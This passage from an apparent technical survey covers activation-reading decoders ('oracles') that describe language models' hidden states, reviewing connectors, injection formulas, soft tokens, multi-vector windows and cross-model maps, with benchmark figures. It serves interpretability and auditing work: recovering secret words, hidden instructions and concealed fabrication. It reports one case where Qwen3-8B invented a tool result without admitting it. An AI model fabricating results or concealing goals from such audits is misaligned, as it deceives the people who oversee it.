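| Goodfire | with low-rank term | 43.6% | 55.2% | 2.8% |
| Topics | scale and bias | 39.3% | 47.0% | 79.4% |
| Topics | full matrix | 22.1% | 32.0% | 93.7% |
| Nothing | scale chosen by hand | 30.1% | 36.4% | 1.3% |

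The full matrix trained on topics did worse on SAE features than the untrained method. A scale and a bias trained on the same topics did better than the untrained method on both sets of features. Even on the collection used for training, the simplest map had a better hit rate than the map with a low-rank term, although the low-rank term lowered the validation loss. So a lower loss doesn't reliably mean better descriptions.

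The Goodfire map with a scale and a bias also did better than the labels it was trained on, which scored 50.8%, or 56.1% with the best of several paraphrases. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, a map with a low-rank term scored 69.7%, against 60.4% for paraphrased labels. A map can do better than its training labels because their errors mostly differ from each other. A small map can't fit all these errors, so it learns what thousands of labels have in common.

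Pepper and colleagues say that the advantage of simple maps carries over to Gemma, but their results only partly support this. When they trained on Gemma's SAE features, the scale and bias did best on new features and on topics. When they trained on topics and tested on SAE features, none of the maps beat the untrained method's hit rate of 28.5%. The rank-64 map scored 26.1%, ahead of the smaller scale and bias at 17.1% and the full matrix at 16.5%.

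For auditing, it matters more whether maps trained on clean, labelled directions can read ordinary hidden states, which mix many things together. The researchers used 500 incomplete statements such as "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", which Llama completes with "Athens" without mentioning Plato. They generated ten descriptions at every layer and at about 20 token positions, using the scale and bias trained on topics. At least one description named the unstated intermediate entity, such as Plato, for 91.0% of the statements, compared with 56.4% without training.

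That is a lenient standard, because each statement had about 6,400 descriptions. Where both methods succeeded at least once, 4.26% of the trained descriptions and 0.38% of the untrained ones named the link. The decoder may also detect *The Republic* in a vector and add Plato from its own knowledge. Still, an elevenfold improvement is substantial for a map that was never trained on such vectors. The equivalent map trained on SAE features reached only 66.4%, and it often just named the current token.

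One map can also serve many layers. When the researchers pooled SAE features from all 32 layers and trained a single scale and bias, the hit rate was 65.7%, compared with 64.7% for 32 separate maps. The small gain may come from training on data from every layer, but it is more surprising that sharing a map didn't lower the hit rate. Either vectors keep roughly the same format across layers, as Chen and colleagues had supposed, or most of the benefit comes from the bias, which can be the same for every layer.

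### Norm matching as a scale and a bias

The injection formula used by Karvonen and colleagues looks different from a connector, but it has the same form as Pepper and colleagues' smallest useful map. This is an inference from the two formulas, not a result from either paper. Write v̂ for v / ‖v‖, the target model's vector at length 1. Norm-matched addition is then

h′ = ‖h‖ v̂ + h

With α = ‖h‖ and b = h, this becomes αv̂ + b. In the earlier example, h was (3, 4), so the scale α is 5 and the bias b is (3, 4).

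The decoder computes h before the injection, so h doesn't depend on v and can act as a bias. Because attention is causal, h depends on the words up to the placeholder ("Layer 18: ?") and not on the question that follows. The bias is therefore the same for every question about a layer-18 vector in the first slot.

Pepper and colleagues train α and b separately, whereas norm matching always sets α to the length of b. They also train b directly, whereas Karvonen and colleagues can change h only through the LoRA weights in the first two blocks. Training can still alter h a great deal, as shown by its enormous growth in their runs with replacement.

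Later blocks normalise their input, so the result depends mainly on the ratio of α to the length of b. Norm matching sets this ratio to 1, and Bauer and colleagues set it to 2. In the capital-letters test, raising the ratio made the output depend more on the vector and less on the bias. A ratio of 2 may have the same effect here, which would fit its better hallucination score. However, a ratio that works for a frozen decoder may not work for a trained one.

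Replacing a placeholder's embedding with a vector of constant length has the form αv̂, with no bias. With a frozen decoder, this form did almost as badly as the identity. Bauer and colleagues also got worse results from this kind of replacement, but the missing bias can't be the whole reason, because a trained decoder can learn the answer format in its weights, and natural language autoencoders work well without a bias. One could test whether the bias matters by freezing the decoder, keeping norm-matched addition, and training only the placeholder's own vector.

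### Can fine-tuning do the work of a connector?

The algebra suggests that a decoder that learns to read raw vectors can absorb only part of the connector into its weights. This derivation is an inference and doesn't come from the papers on activation reading.

Let M be one of the matrices with which the decoder's first block reads its input, such as the one that computes attention keys. Leave out normalisation and the bias. With a connector W and a frozen decoder, the block reads MWv. With the raw vector and a fine-tuned matrix, it reads (M + ΔM)v. These are equal for every v if

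ΔM = M(W − I)

where I is the identity matrix. So a change to the weights can reproduce exactly what the first block reads from the placeholder.

LoRA, however, can only make changes of limited rank, and M(W − I) may have full rank. If W is the identity plus a rank-64 term UVᵀ, then ΔM = MUVᵀ, which rank-64 LoRA can represent. A uniform scale makes little difference, since normalisation removes it. LoRA can therefore represent Pepper and colleagues' best map for SAE features, apart from its bias, but not an arbitrary full matrix.

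The bigger problem is the residual stream, the running total to which the block adds its output. Fine-tuning has not changed what is already in that total, which is Wv with a connector and still the raw v without one. In one example, the connector swaps the two coordinates of a vector and M is the identity. The raw vector is (4, 0), and the first block's update is (1, 0).

| | Connector, frozen weights | Raw vector, changed weights |
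|---|---|---|
| First block reads from the placeholder | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| Running total afterwards | (1, 4) | (5, 0) |
| Second block reads, if unchanged | (1, 4) | (5, 0) |
| Second block reads, if it also swaps | – | (0, 5) |
| First block reads from a word at (1, 3) | (1, 3) | (3, 1) |

Changing the second block in the same way doesn't solve the problem, because the changed block swaps the first block's update along with the vector, giving (0, 5) instead of (1, 4). It would need to treat the update and the vector differently, which is possible only if they lie in different directions.

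In the last row, the decoder also misreads the words of the question, because new weights apply to every token, whereas a connector acts only on the injected vector. A low-rank change can avoid this if it responds only to directions that hidden states use and word embeddings don't. In the example, a word at (2, 2) would be unchanged. Training on written questions should favour such changes, but they further restrict what the weights can imitate.

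Adila and Cooper (2025), in *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*, studied the reverse question of when shifting a block's input can replace a change to its weights. An MLP of the usual kind reads its input through two matrices, W_g and W_u. To imitate changes δW_g and δW_u, a shift δh must satisfy both

W_g δh ≈ (δW_g)h and W_u δh ≈ (δW_u)h

A single shift often can't do both. Replacing a connector with weight changes is easier in this respect because each matrix can have its own correction.

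The same limit on the residual stream appears in a theorem in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). They write a block as x + W₂F(x), where F(x) is what the MLP computes before its last matrix. Fine-tuning W₂ changes the second term but not x. In a small Llama model, the norm of the MLP's output was only 40 to 70% of the norm of the whole block's output, so x is a large part of the block's output.

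LoRA can still be a good choice, because it also changes all the later blocks, which can compensate for much of what the first block can't do. A decoder doesn't have to copy a connector to give good answers. In Pepper and colleagues' own comparison, LoRA and a connector scored about the same.

It suggests that the two can complement each other, as *Universal Activation Verbalizer* and similar systems assume when they train both. But Adila and colleagues warn that weight changes and activation shifts trained together tend to learn the same thing early on and gain little over either alone. When they forced the two to work in different directions, the combination beat the better single method by up to 3.8%. They applied the shifts at every block and used ordinary language tasks, so connectors may not have the same problem.

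### Oracles made from constant vectors

If most of Pepper and colleagues' gain comes from one constant vector, constant vectors might also replace LoRA. Work outside activation reading had already hinted at this. *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models* describes training one *steering vector* for each layer of Qwen3-4B-Base. A steering vector is added to the model's hidden states and is the same for every text. With the model frozen, training 92,000 to 276,000 parameters made it behave much like a chat assistant, although it still had trouble ending its turns. The author takes this to mean that the base model already had the ability and only needed something to select it.

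A 2026 post, *trained steering vectors may work as activation oracles*, applies the idea to Karvonen and colleagues' oracle for Qwen3-8B. The author kept the question-mark placeholders, norm-matched addition and nearly the same million training examples, but replaced LoRA with two steering vectors in each of the 36 layers, one after attention and one after the MLP. These vectors have 36 × 2 × 4,096, or about 295,000, parameters, compared with about 175 million for the LoRA weights.

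On Taboo, the secret-word task, this oracle came close to the LoRA version when it read a single hidden state from the start of the assistant's turn. It did much worse on PersonaQA, answering 6.8% of the open-ended questions about invented people correctly, or 11.5% when the author primed the target model before collecting the hidden states. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, the open-weight oracles reached about 14% and untrained decoders about 5%, so without priming the steering vectors were hardly better than an untrained decoder. The author also found the steering vectors more sensitive to the source text of the hidden states.

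A constant vector shifts every input by the same amount, which may explain the difference between the tasks. Such a shift can make the decoder name whatever concept is prominent, and that may be enough for Taboo, where the target model is giving hints about a single word. In PersonaQA, the decoder must use the question to pick out one of six facts, perhaps from a faint trace in the hidden state. If the frozen weights can't already do this, a constant shift helps little, whereas LoRA can change how the decoder processes each input. This is a guess, and the post reports preliminary results for only one model.

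In ablations, accuracy fell to chance when the author removed either the steering vectors or the injected ones, so this oracle's answers depend on the vector it receives. The LoRA oracle still got 60% on PersonaQA's yes/no questions with nothing injected, which suggests that its larger set of weights had learned something about which answers are likely. The author suspects a bug in how the original code generates questions whose answer is no, so the yes/no scores aren't directly comparable with the ones Karvonen and colleagues published.

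## One vector or a sequence of vectors

A 50-token text leaves 1,800 hidden states behind in a 36-layer model, one for each token at each layer. Injection formulas and connectors mostly treat these vectors one at a time, so they don't settle how many of them the decoder should get. They also leave open how many slots the chosen vectors should fill. Existing systems cover four combinations:

| Source vectors | Slots | Systems |
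|---|---|---|
| one | one | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues; Pepper and colleagues |
| one | many | Zhao and colleagues; *Universal Activation Verbalizer* |
| many | the same number | Pan and colleagues; Karvonen and colleagues; Gressel and colleagues |
| many | fewer | the Q-Former in BLIP-2, for images; the pooled slot of Bazzani and Mossing |

### Several slots for one vector

Spreading a vector over more slots can't add information. The connector computes every soft token from the hidden state h and nothing else, so two texts that leave the same h behind also produce the same soft tokens, and no decoder can tell them apart. If I(a; b) is the amount of information that b gives about a, then for K soft tokens

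I(text; z₁, …, z_K) ≤ I(text; h)

More slots can still make the information easier to extract. An attention head computes a weighted sum of Vxᵢ over earlier positions i, where xᵢ is the normalised vector at position i and V is a matrix shared by all positions. If the hidden state fills only one slot, with vector x, the question can change that slot's weight but not Vx. V also discards much of x. In Llama-3.1-8B, the V matrices of all the heads in a layer together reduce the 4,096 numbers at each position to 1,024.

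Suppose a head always copies the first number of whatever it attends to, and the hidden state is (3, 7), where 3 stands for a film review's verdict and 7 for the film's genre. With a single slot, the head copies the 3 even when the question is about the genre. A connector can rearrange the same two numbers into two soft tokens, (3, 7) and (7, 3), with some mark that distinguishes them. A question about the genre can then direct the head to (7, 3), so that it copies the 7. Each slot also passes separately through all of the decoder's MLPs, so more slots mean more computation on the same vector.

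Identical copies, such as the five that SelfIE writes, don't give the head different things to choose from. They can still increase the vector's share of attention. If one slot would get 10% of a head's attention and everything else 90%, five equally attractive slots get 5 · 0.1 / (5 · 0.1 + 0.9), or about 36%. (This ignores any effect of position.)

### How many soft tokens help

Zhao and colleagues varied the number of soft tokens from 1 to 32 while reconstructing 16-token texts from one vector. Reconstruction improved up to 16 soft tokens and got worse at 32. Because of their skip path, even a single soft token contains nearly all of the hidden state, so the extra tokens seem to help by making that information easier for the decoder to read. However, each additional token also enlarges the connector's last matrix, which might improve results by itself.

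For question answering, the results in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* are different. The source texts had at most 64 tokens, and the connector was an MLP:

| Soft tokens | Reported parameters | Expected with a bottleneck of 3,072 | Expected with no bottleneck | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.7M | 99.6M | 126M | 1.6833 |
| 16 | 162.6M | 162.5M | 231M | 1.6921 |
| 64 | 540M | 540M | 860M | 1.6880 |
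| 128 | 1,044M | 1,043M | 1,699M | 1.7407 |

According to a note in the paper, none of these runs had a bottleneck layer, but the parameter counts show that all four did. With a bottleneck of 3,072, the last matrix has 2,560 × 3,072 (about 7.9 million) parameters per soft token, and the layers before it have about 37 million in total, which matches the reported size in every row. The 64-token run also has the same size and scores as the run listed elsewhere in the paper with a bottleneck of 3,072, so they are almost certainly the same run.

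The bottleneck reduces the hidden state to 3,072 numbers, and eight soft tokens of width 2,560 already have room for 20,480, so adding more soft tokens can rearrange the information from the hidden state but can't add to it.

The researchers recommend using about as many soft tokens as the longest input has tokens, which is 64 here. Their results support that number only as an upper limit. Eight soft tokens gave a slightly lower loss than 64, with less than a fifth of the parameters. The 128-token run was clearly worse, by 0.053, far more than the variation between repeated runs of the same system. The researchers suggest that too many soft tokens add redundancy or noise and make training harder. They didn't vary the number for their Q-Former, so we don't know whether it needs all 64.

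In both papers, using more soft tokens than there are tokens in the text made results worse. Their results differ for smaller numbers of soft tokens, perhaps because the tasks differ. A frozen decoder that has to write out 16 tokens in order may benefit from a separate soft token for each. A decoder tuned with LoRA to name a country or a mood doesn't need that many, because it can learn to extract the relevant information from fewer.

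### How much of a text one vector holds

A single vector may not contain enough information, however many slots it fills. Zhao and colleagues trained separate connectors for texts of different lengths. Each connector read only the last token's vector and used one soft token for each token of the text. Llama-3.1-8B was both target and decoder for the shorter texts, and Llama-3.2-3B filled both roles for the longest.

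| Text length in tokens | Model | Shared words (ROUGE-1) | Shared word pairs (ROUGE-2) | Names kept | Topic kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8B | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| 16 | 8B | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| 32 | 8B | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 8B | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 3B | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 128 | 3B | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| 256 | 3B | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.68 |

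GPT-4.1-mini gave the scores for names and topic, and it was slightly more generous than human raters.

The wording disappears much faster than the topic. One 64-token passage described the office of Advocate General for Northern Ireland, created in 2010. The decoder instead described an office created in 1999 and connected with the Scottish Parliament. The topic is close, but nearly every fact is wrong. The word score levels off between 128 and 256 tokens, probably because long texts share many common words by chance. The score for word pairs is close to zero by then, so the vector probably doesn't keep a constant share of the words.

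These figures depend on the connector and the decoder as well as on the capacity of the hidden state. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that language models map different inputs to different hidden states. In principle, then, even the vector at the end of a long text identifies the text, but this system recovers less of the text as its length grows. In practice, a user of the decoder can get a rough idea of a long passage from one vector, but few reliable details.

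### Giving the decoder a sequence

The obvious remedy is to provide more vectors. Karvonen and colleagues compared giving their oracles the vectors of every token in the prompt with giving them the vector of one token they expected to be informative. For Taboo and the task of guessing the user's gender, the single token was the one that opens the assistant's turn. For the Secret Side Constraint task, it was the end of the tag around the encoded instruction, and for PersonaQA it was the last token of the person's name.

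The full sequence did better on every task except Taboo. Copying the prompt can't explain its advantage on gender or PersonaQA, because those prompts don't contain the answer. Copying might contribute on the Secret Side Constraint task, where the prompt contains the instruction in encoded form.

On Taboo, the single vector was noticeably better, especially for the oracle trained only on questions about system prompts, whose accuracy rose from 4.4% to 21.6%. The oracle trained on the full mixture scored about 21% when it read the whole prompt, so for this task, choosing the right token helped about as much as all the additional training data.

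The full sequence includes the start-of-turn vector, but the oracle evidently failed to pick it out from the rest. Bazzani and Mossing's Taboo tests on Qwen3-8B help explain why. Descriptions of vectors from the start of the assistant's turn mentioned the secret word far more often than descriptions of vectors from anywhere else. The other vectors in the prompt are therefore mostly distractions, and an oracle that answers from one of them is likely to name the wrong word.

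An intermediate number of vectors can also work best. On the gender task, Karvonen and colleagues raised accuracy from 0.970 to 0.995 by using only the last ten tokens, which include the end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's. For vectors representing the difference between two models, they used the first ten tokens, because earlier work had found that traces of narrow fine-tuning are often strongest there.

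An oracle can only handle such different inputs if it has trained on them, so Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of vectors in all three training tasks:

| Training task | Fewer vectors | More vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Context prediction | one vector, in half of the examples | a run of 1 to 50 neighbouring vectors, in the other half |
| Classification | one vector, in two-thirds | a run of 1 to 50, in one-third |
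| Questions about a system prompt | a run of 1 to 3, in half | every vector in the chosen part of the conversation, in the other half |

For context prediction, the main text of their paper gives a range of 1 to 20, while the appendix gives 1 to 50. Overall, a little over half of the million examples contain a single vector. Classification has the largest share, to discourage text inversion. This mixture also limits what we can conclude about older decoders from the Taboo result. Pan and colleagues trained LatentQA only on full sequences, so it might not benefit from a single vector in the same way.

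The Claude Haiku 3.5 oracle was trained on either a single vector or two to five vectors. In tests with several vectors, it received the last three.

### Wider windows

Gressel and colleagues provide the clearest measurements of what additional vectors contribute. Their decoder lists the instructions behind a response, normally from the vectors of the last 128 response tokens. They shortened this window without retraining the system:

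| Vectors | Coverage | Coverage of injected or hidden instructions | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.528 | 0.392 | 0.059 |
| 32 | 0.616 | 0.524 | 0.033 |
| 64 | 0.687 | 0.664 | 0.025 |
| 128 | 0.767 | 0.758 | 0.020 |

Each doubling of the window length added 0.07 to 0.09 to coverage, with no sign of levelling off by 128. Coverage rose most for injected and hidden instructions, perhaps because they affect only parts of a response, which a short window can miss.

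However, the decoder had trained only on windows of 128 vectors, so the shorter inputs were unfamiliar as well as less informative. A decoder trained on 16 vectors would presumably do better with 16 than this one did. The results show that this decoder needs its full window, but they probably overstate how much information the extra vectors add.

The position of the window mattered less than its width. When Gressel and colleagues moved a 128-vector window along the response, coverage was 0.794 for the first 128 tokens and between 0.664 and 0.710 for later windows. Only 182 of the 1,000 responses were long enough for the last window, so these figures don't all describe the same responses. Still, most instructions seem to leave traces throughout a response.

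Bauer and colleagues found a similar benefit with oracles that answer questions. In one test, the oracle has to explain why Qwen3-8B is about to abandon its line of reasoning. Karvonen and colleagues' original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when it read only the final token's vector, and 2.10 when it read the last 50. With about 20 vectors, it did as well as Qwen3-8B did when answering the same question from the full text, and with 50 it did better.

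This comparison is also some evidence against text inversion. Even if the oracle recovered the text perfectly, it would have only the text that Qwen3-8B already had. However, the oracle's training in answering questions could explain some of its lead.

Bauer and colleagues also report that hallucinations fell roughly in proportion to the number of positions they supplied. Gressel and colleagues found that each doubling of the number of positions reduced hallucinations by less than the one before. Both patterns make sense if the evidence for a claim is spread over many tokens, since a decoder given only part of it has to fill in the rest.

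The vectors can come from positions that aren't next to each other. Karvonen and colleagues used single vectors and unbroken runs. Bauer and colleagues fed their own oracles random subsets of the available positions, and the change made no significant difference to the oracles' scores. A researcher could therefore sample positions from across a long text instead of choosing one passage.

### Several layers of the same token

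A sequence can also consist of one token's vectors from several layers. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on vectors from three layers but gave them only one layer at a time. They found that the choice among these layers hardly mattered for classification, and the oracles also performed well on layers at 33% and 66% depth, which were not used in training. Vectors from the bottom tenth of the model gave much worse results. On the three secret-keeping tasks, vectors from half depth worked better than those from three-quarters depth.

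Bauer and colleagues swept the layers of Qwen3-8B and got the best results at layer 22, about 62% of the way up. Switching from layer 18 to layer 22 raised the AObench score by 0.025, and feeding layers 21 to 25 together raised it by about 0.05. The largest gains were on tasks that compare two models. Using five vectors per token makes the prompt longer and training slower, and they note that one well-chosen layer gives most of the benefit.

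Neighbouring layers contain similar vectors, so part of the gain from using five layers could come from repetition. Five near-copies receive more attention than one, as in the 10% and 36% example, and the same researchers found that strengthening the injected vector also helped a little. Feeding in the layer 22 vector five times would show how much the other four layers contribute.

Bazzani and Mossing provide better evidence that layers contain different information. They trained their baseline decoder only on layer-24 vectors from Qwen3-8B, but for six of the Taboo models, including those with the secret words "snow", "ship" and "moon", it revealed the word more reliably when they gave it a vector from an early layer. They also implanted concepts at layer 12 by adding a steering vector, and the decoder named these concepts more reliably from layer 12 or 18 than from layer 24.

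They then trained a decoder on 28 vectors from the same token, one from each of layers 8 to 35. It did better at both tasks and about as well as the baseline or better on the others. They point out that the gain on implanted concepts isn't surprising, because the decoder now received the layer where they had added the concept. The Taboo result is more useful for auditing, where nobody knows in advance which layer holds the secret.

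### Merging many vectors into fewer slots

One slot for each vector becomes expensive with long transcripts, and natural language autoencoders cost even more because of their long descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the vectors of w consecutive tokens and describing the average:

h̄ = (1/w) · Σ hᵢ / ‖hᵢ‖

Averaging weights every token equally, so how well it preserves information depends on how many tokens share that information. Suppose the average covers w = 16 tokens, whose vectors also contain unrelated content that points in random directions. Averaging shrinks the unrelated content to about 1/√16, or 1/4, of its strength. A signal in only one vector shrinks to 1/16, so it becomes a quarter as strong relative to the unrelated content. A signal present in all 16 vectors keeps its full strength, so it becomes four times as strong relative to that content.

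Their tests show both effects. On Taboo, where the secret word is concentrated at the start of the assistant's turn, recovery of the word fell steadily as the window widened. In the other test, Qwen3-8B had a clerical task with a broken tool and made up a result without admitting it. The researchers checked whether the descriptions mentioned the fabrication, with phrases such as "mock license records". Any vector in the made-up passage was about equally likely to reveal it, and averaging helped until the window became longer than the passage. Scores on this test varied a lot between training runs, so the general pattern is more trustworthy than the result at any particular width.

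Bazzani and Mossing also trained a version on averaged vectors, using single tokens in 75% of the examples and averages over windows of 4, 16, 64 or 256 tokens in the rest. With wide windows, this version was better at recovering secret words and implanted concepts than one trained only on single tokens. With single tokens, it did about as well on most tests and somewhat better on Taboo, an improvement they say they can't explain.

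An attention layer can give more weight to the vectors that matter. In the pooled slot of their improved decoder, the current token's vector acts as the query, and the slot receives

z = softmax(τ · q̂K̂ᵀ) · V

Here q̂ is the current token's layer-24 vector, scaled to length 1. The rows of K and V come from multiplying each earlier token's layer-24 vector by two trained matrices, and K̂ is K with its rows scaled to length 1. The trained number τ controls how sharply the weights concentrate on the best matches. If one earlier vector matters far more than the others, it can take most of the weight, whereas a plain average over 256 tokens would give it less than half a percent. The result is only one vector, so the layer can't pass on many separate facts from the earlier text. A Q-Former with several queries could produce several summaries, as it does for images, but Bazzani and Mossing use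 only one query.

### Knowing where an answer came from

A sequence makes text inversion easier and also makes an answer harder to trace to a particular token. If an oracle receives 50 vectors and its output describes the model as unsure, the uncertainty could concern any statement in the passage. A researcher who gives the oracle one vector per question can find the token at which the uncertainty appears.

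Karvonen and colleagues gave the oracle one vector at a time from Qwen3-8B's description of the film *Her*, which contained three errors among 14 details, and asked whether the model was confident in the statement. The oracle flagged three statements, two of which were errors. This was a single informal example, and asking Qwen3-8B follow-up questions about its own answer worked about as well. But the example shows a use for which a whole sequence would be less suitable.

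A single vector doesn't rule out copying either. A decoder that can recover half the words of a 16-token sentence may be able to answer a simple question about it from those words. A single vector better prevents the decoder from copying details of longer texts, because it can recover much less of their wording.

The main difficulty with using a single vector is choosing which token to take it from. In the tests on secrets, the researchers had a good idea of where to look and could check their choice against known answers. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a token may be hard in a real audit, and recommend the full sequence as the simplest option. A decoder can also be sensitive to position. When they always took the classification vector from the same place during training, the oracle generalised poorly to other positions, so they chose it at random from the last few tokens.

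Another option is to read several vectors separately and combine the answers. Bazzani and Mossing did this to find out what Qwen3-8B's hidden states reveal about a text's author or period. They had the decoder describe four to eight randomly chosen positions, then gave all the descriptions to Qwen3-8B and asked for the writer's age group, the writer's native language or the period of the book. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen3-8B was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text itself. Each description belongs to a known token, so a researcher can check which positions support the answer. However, the method needs several long descriptions for each text and can miss a secret that appears at only one token.

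## Reading the hidden states of a different model

In most of the systems so far, the decoder is a copy of the target model. Using a different model can be more practical. A small decoder can read a large model's hidden states with little compute, and a lab that studies many models could maintain a single decoder for all of them. But the system then has to convert each vector from the target model's format to the decoder's.

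### Why the vector needs translating

A hidden state needs a map to fit a model of a different width. It still needs one when the widths match, because nothing makes two models use the same direction for the same concept. This applies to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, which both have a width of 4,096.

To see why, take a model and rotate all its hidden states, so that h becomes Rh. Then change the weights to compensate. Each matrix M that reads from the residual stream becomes MR⁻¹, and each matrix N that writes to it becomes RN. Since

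MR⁻¹(Rh) = Mh

every layer computes what it did before, and the rotated model produces the same text. (A rotation doesn't change lengths, so normalisation still works once its learned weights are part of M.) Training only rewards the text, so it has little reason to prefer one rotation to another. Two models that start from different random weights will almost certainly end up with different ones. If the first uses (1, 0) for "French" and the second uses (1, 0) for "plural", the second will misread a raw vector from the first.

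A single matrix can only approximate the translation between two models' hidden states, because real models differ in depth, training data and what they have learned. The translation could be perfect if the models differed only by a rotation. Fine-tuning, however, usually changes a model's weights only a little, so the oracles of Karvonen and colleagues could read fine-tuned versions of their target models without any map.

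In principle, a trained decoder could learn another model's vector format by itself. In *Meta-Models*, Costarelli, Allen and Field (2024) replaced placeholders in phi-2, a small Microsoft model, with vectors from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct immediately after phi-2's embedding layer. They fine-tuned phi-2 to answer yes/no questions about sentiment, emotion and language, then tested whether it could tell when Llama was lying. A version trained only on sentiment was right about 75% of the time. Adding the emotion and language data lowered this to about 50%, which is chance. The results were erratic and each mixture had only two runs, so the best scores may be partly due to luck. It is also unclear how Llama's vectors fit phi-2's width of 2,560, since the description of the architecture mentions no map.

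### Fitting a map to paired text

One way to find a map is to run both models on the same text and fit a matrix A and a bias b that minimise

Σ ‖A h + b − h\*‖²

where h is the target model's vector for a token and h\* is the decoder's.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues fitted such maps within model families. When they used a larger model to predict a smaller one's next token, precision was highest when the source and target layers were at similar depths, and inserting the vector worked best in the larger model's early layers. They also had Vicuna 13B describe people and places from the vectors of Vicuna 7B. Its descriptions were generally closer to Wikipedia's than those Vicuna 7B wrote from its own vectors, for both famous and obscure names. This benefit depends on the larger model being better at describing vectors. In the Pythia family, the smaller model gave better descriptions of its own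 vectors than the larger one did, and reading across models helped less.

*SAEVerbalizer* uses the same kind of map to explain SAE features. The researchers first fine-tuned the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to describe its own features, adding each feature's direction to the hidden states at layer 16. They trained only the layers above 16, so the vectors at that layer stayed as they were in the original model, and a map fitted to the original also works for the fine-tuned version. They then fitted maps to that layer from layer 7 of the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and layer 9 of the 4-billion-parameter one. All three layers are about a quarter of the way up their models. The models share a tokenizer, so their tokens line up exactly. Models that split text differently would need an extra step to match positions.

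### Mapping a direction that will be added

The map learns from hidden states, but an SAE feature is not a hidden state. It is a direction, a change that the SAE can add to a hidden state. To translate it, the program has to ask how much the map's output changes when the feature is added to its input. For a map A(x) = Wx + b, a hidden state h and a feature v, this change is

A(h + v) − A(h) = W(h + v) + b − Wh − b = Wv

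The bias cancels, and so does h, so the answer is the same whichever hidden state one starts from.

Suppose that W maps (x, y) to (y, 2x), and that b = (10, 0), h = (1, 2) and v = (1, 0).

- A(h) = (2, 2) + (10, 0) = (12, 2)
- A(h + v) = (2, 4) + (10, 0) = (12, 4)
- the change is (0, 2), which equals Wv

Treating v as a point instead gives A(v) = (10, 2), about 79 degrees away from the correct direction. A second feature, (0, 1), should become (1, 0), at right angles to the correct result for v, but treating it as a point gives (11, 0). The two wrong vectors are only 11 degrees apart. Norm matching then shrinks both to the same length, so the decoder receives nearly the same vector for two unrelated features.

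The bias in a fitted map can be large, because it accounts for the difference between the two models' average hidden states. It should be included when the output replaces a whole hidden state. When the output is added to the decoder's own vector, that vector is already a complete hidden state, so including the bias would count the average twice. The bias should also be left out when translating the difference between two hidden states, because it cancels in the subtraction. If the connector is an MLP, the change in output from adding a direction to a hidden state h depends on h, so the direction has no single correct translation.

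The table gives the share of 1,000 features whose new description agreed with their existing label, according to a judge model. The stricter test includes only features with especially clear labels.

| Features from | Decoder | Standard test | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | the same model | 17.6% | 14.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 27B, through the map | 18.2% | 17.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | the same model | 37.6% | 39.4% |
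| Gemma 3 4B | 27B, through the map | 32.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | the same model | 52.3% | 56.1% |

The large decoder explains the 1-billion-parameter model's features slightly better than that model does, but it explains the 4-billion-parameter model's features worse than that model does. It was also trained on 48,000 labelled features, twice as many as either small model. A larger decoder evidently doesn't make up for everything the map loses. One possible reason is that squared error mostly rewards matching the largest variations between hidden states, and many features may lie in directions that vary little. However, the map required no labelled features from the small models, which each needed 24,000 to explain their own features.

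### A new connector for an existing decoder

A connector can also learn from the decoder's answers, as most of those described earlier do. In *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, the researchers tested whether a decoder that had learned to answer questions about one model could be reused for another. The procedure, here called *connector-only transfer*, goes as follows:

1. Choose a first target model and train a connector for it with the decoder frozen.
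2. Train that connector further on questions, together with LoRA weights in the decoder.
3. Freeze the LoRA weights and discard the connector.
4. Collect hidden states from a second target model.
5. Train a new connector from scratch on these, changing nothing in the decoder.

The LoRA weights were trained for answering questions from a certain kind of soft token, so the new connector has to produce that kind from a different model's hidden states. Unlike the fitted maps, the connector is trained without the decoder's own hidden states for the same text, so the two models don't need a shared tokenizer.

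With Qwen3-4B as both target and decoder, LoRA weights learned from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave a ROUGE-L score of 0.260. Full training on Qwen's own vectors gave 0.254. It would be surprising if borrowed weights were really better, and the comparison isn't a fair one. The fully trained system used an older recipe, with LoRA weights of rank 16 instead of 64 and different learning rates. The reverse transfer helps to interpret the result. All four systems here use Qwen3-4B as the decoder:

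| Target model | LoRA learned from Llama's vectors | LoRA learned from Qwen's vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.274 (full training) | 0.257 (transferred) |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.260 (transferred) | 0.254 (full training) |

The weights learned from Llama's vectors do better for both targets. The weights learned from Qwen's vectors apparently come from the older recipe, so their lower rank could explain both gaps. If so, the 0.017 lost in the transfer to Llama overstates how much transfer hurts, and the 0.006 gained in the transfer to Qwen isn't evidence that transfer helps. The scores still stay close, which suggests that much of what the decoder learns about answering questions isn't specific to one target model. The loss on Llama was largest for questions about facts, where ROUGE-L fell from 0.265 to 0.240.

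Connector-only transfer avoids retraining the decoder, but every new target model still needs a connector for each layer of interest.

A separate saving comes from using a small decoder. For Gemma-3-12B, the researchers compared self-decoding with full training of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen decoder:

| Decoder | Reconstruction stage, GPU-hours per epoch | Question stage, GPU-hours per epoch | Validation loss |
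|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B itself | 7.1 | 26.5 | 1.6004 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.7 | 11.6 | 1.6594 |

The paper attributes the saving to storing the hidden states in advance, so that the target model doesn't occupy memory during training. But they could be stored for self-decoding too, so most of the saving presumably comes from training through a decoder a third of the size. The difference in loss is hard to interpret because Gemma and Qwen split text into different tokens and the loss is an average per token.

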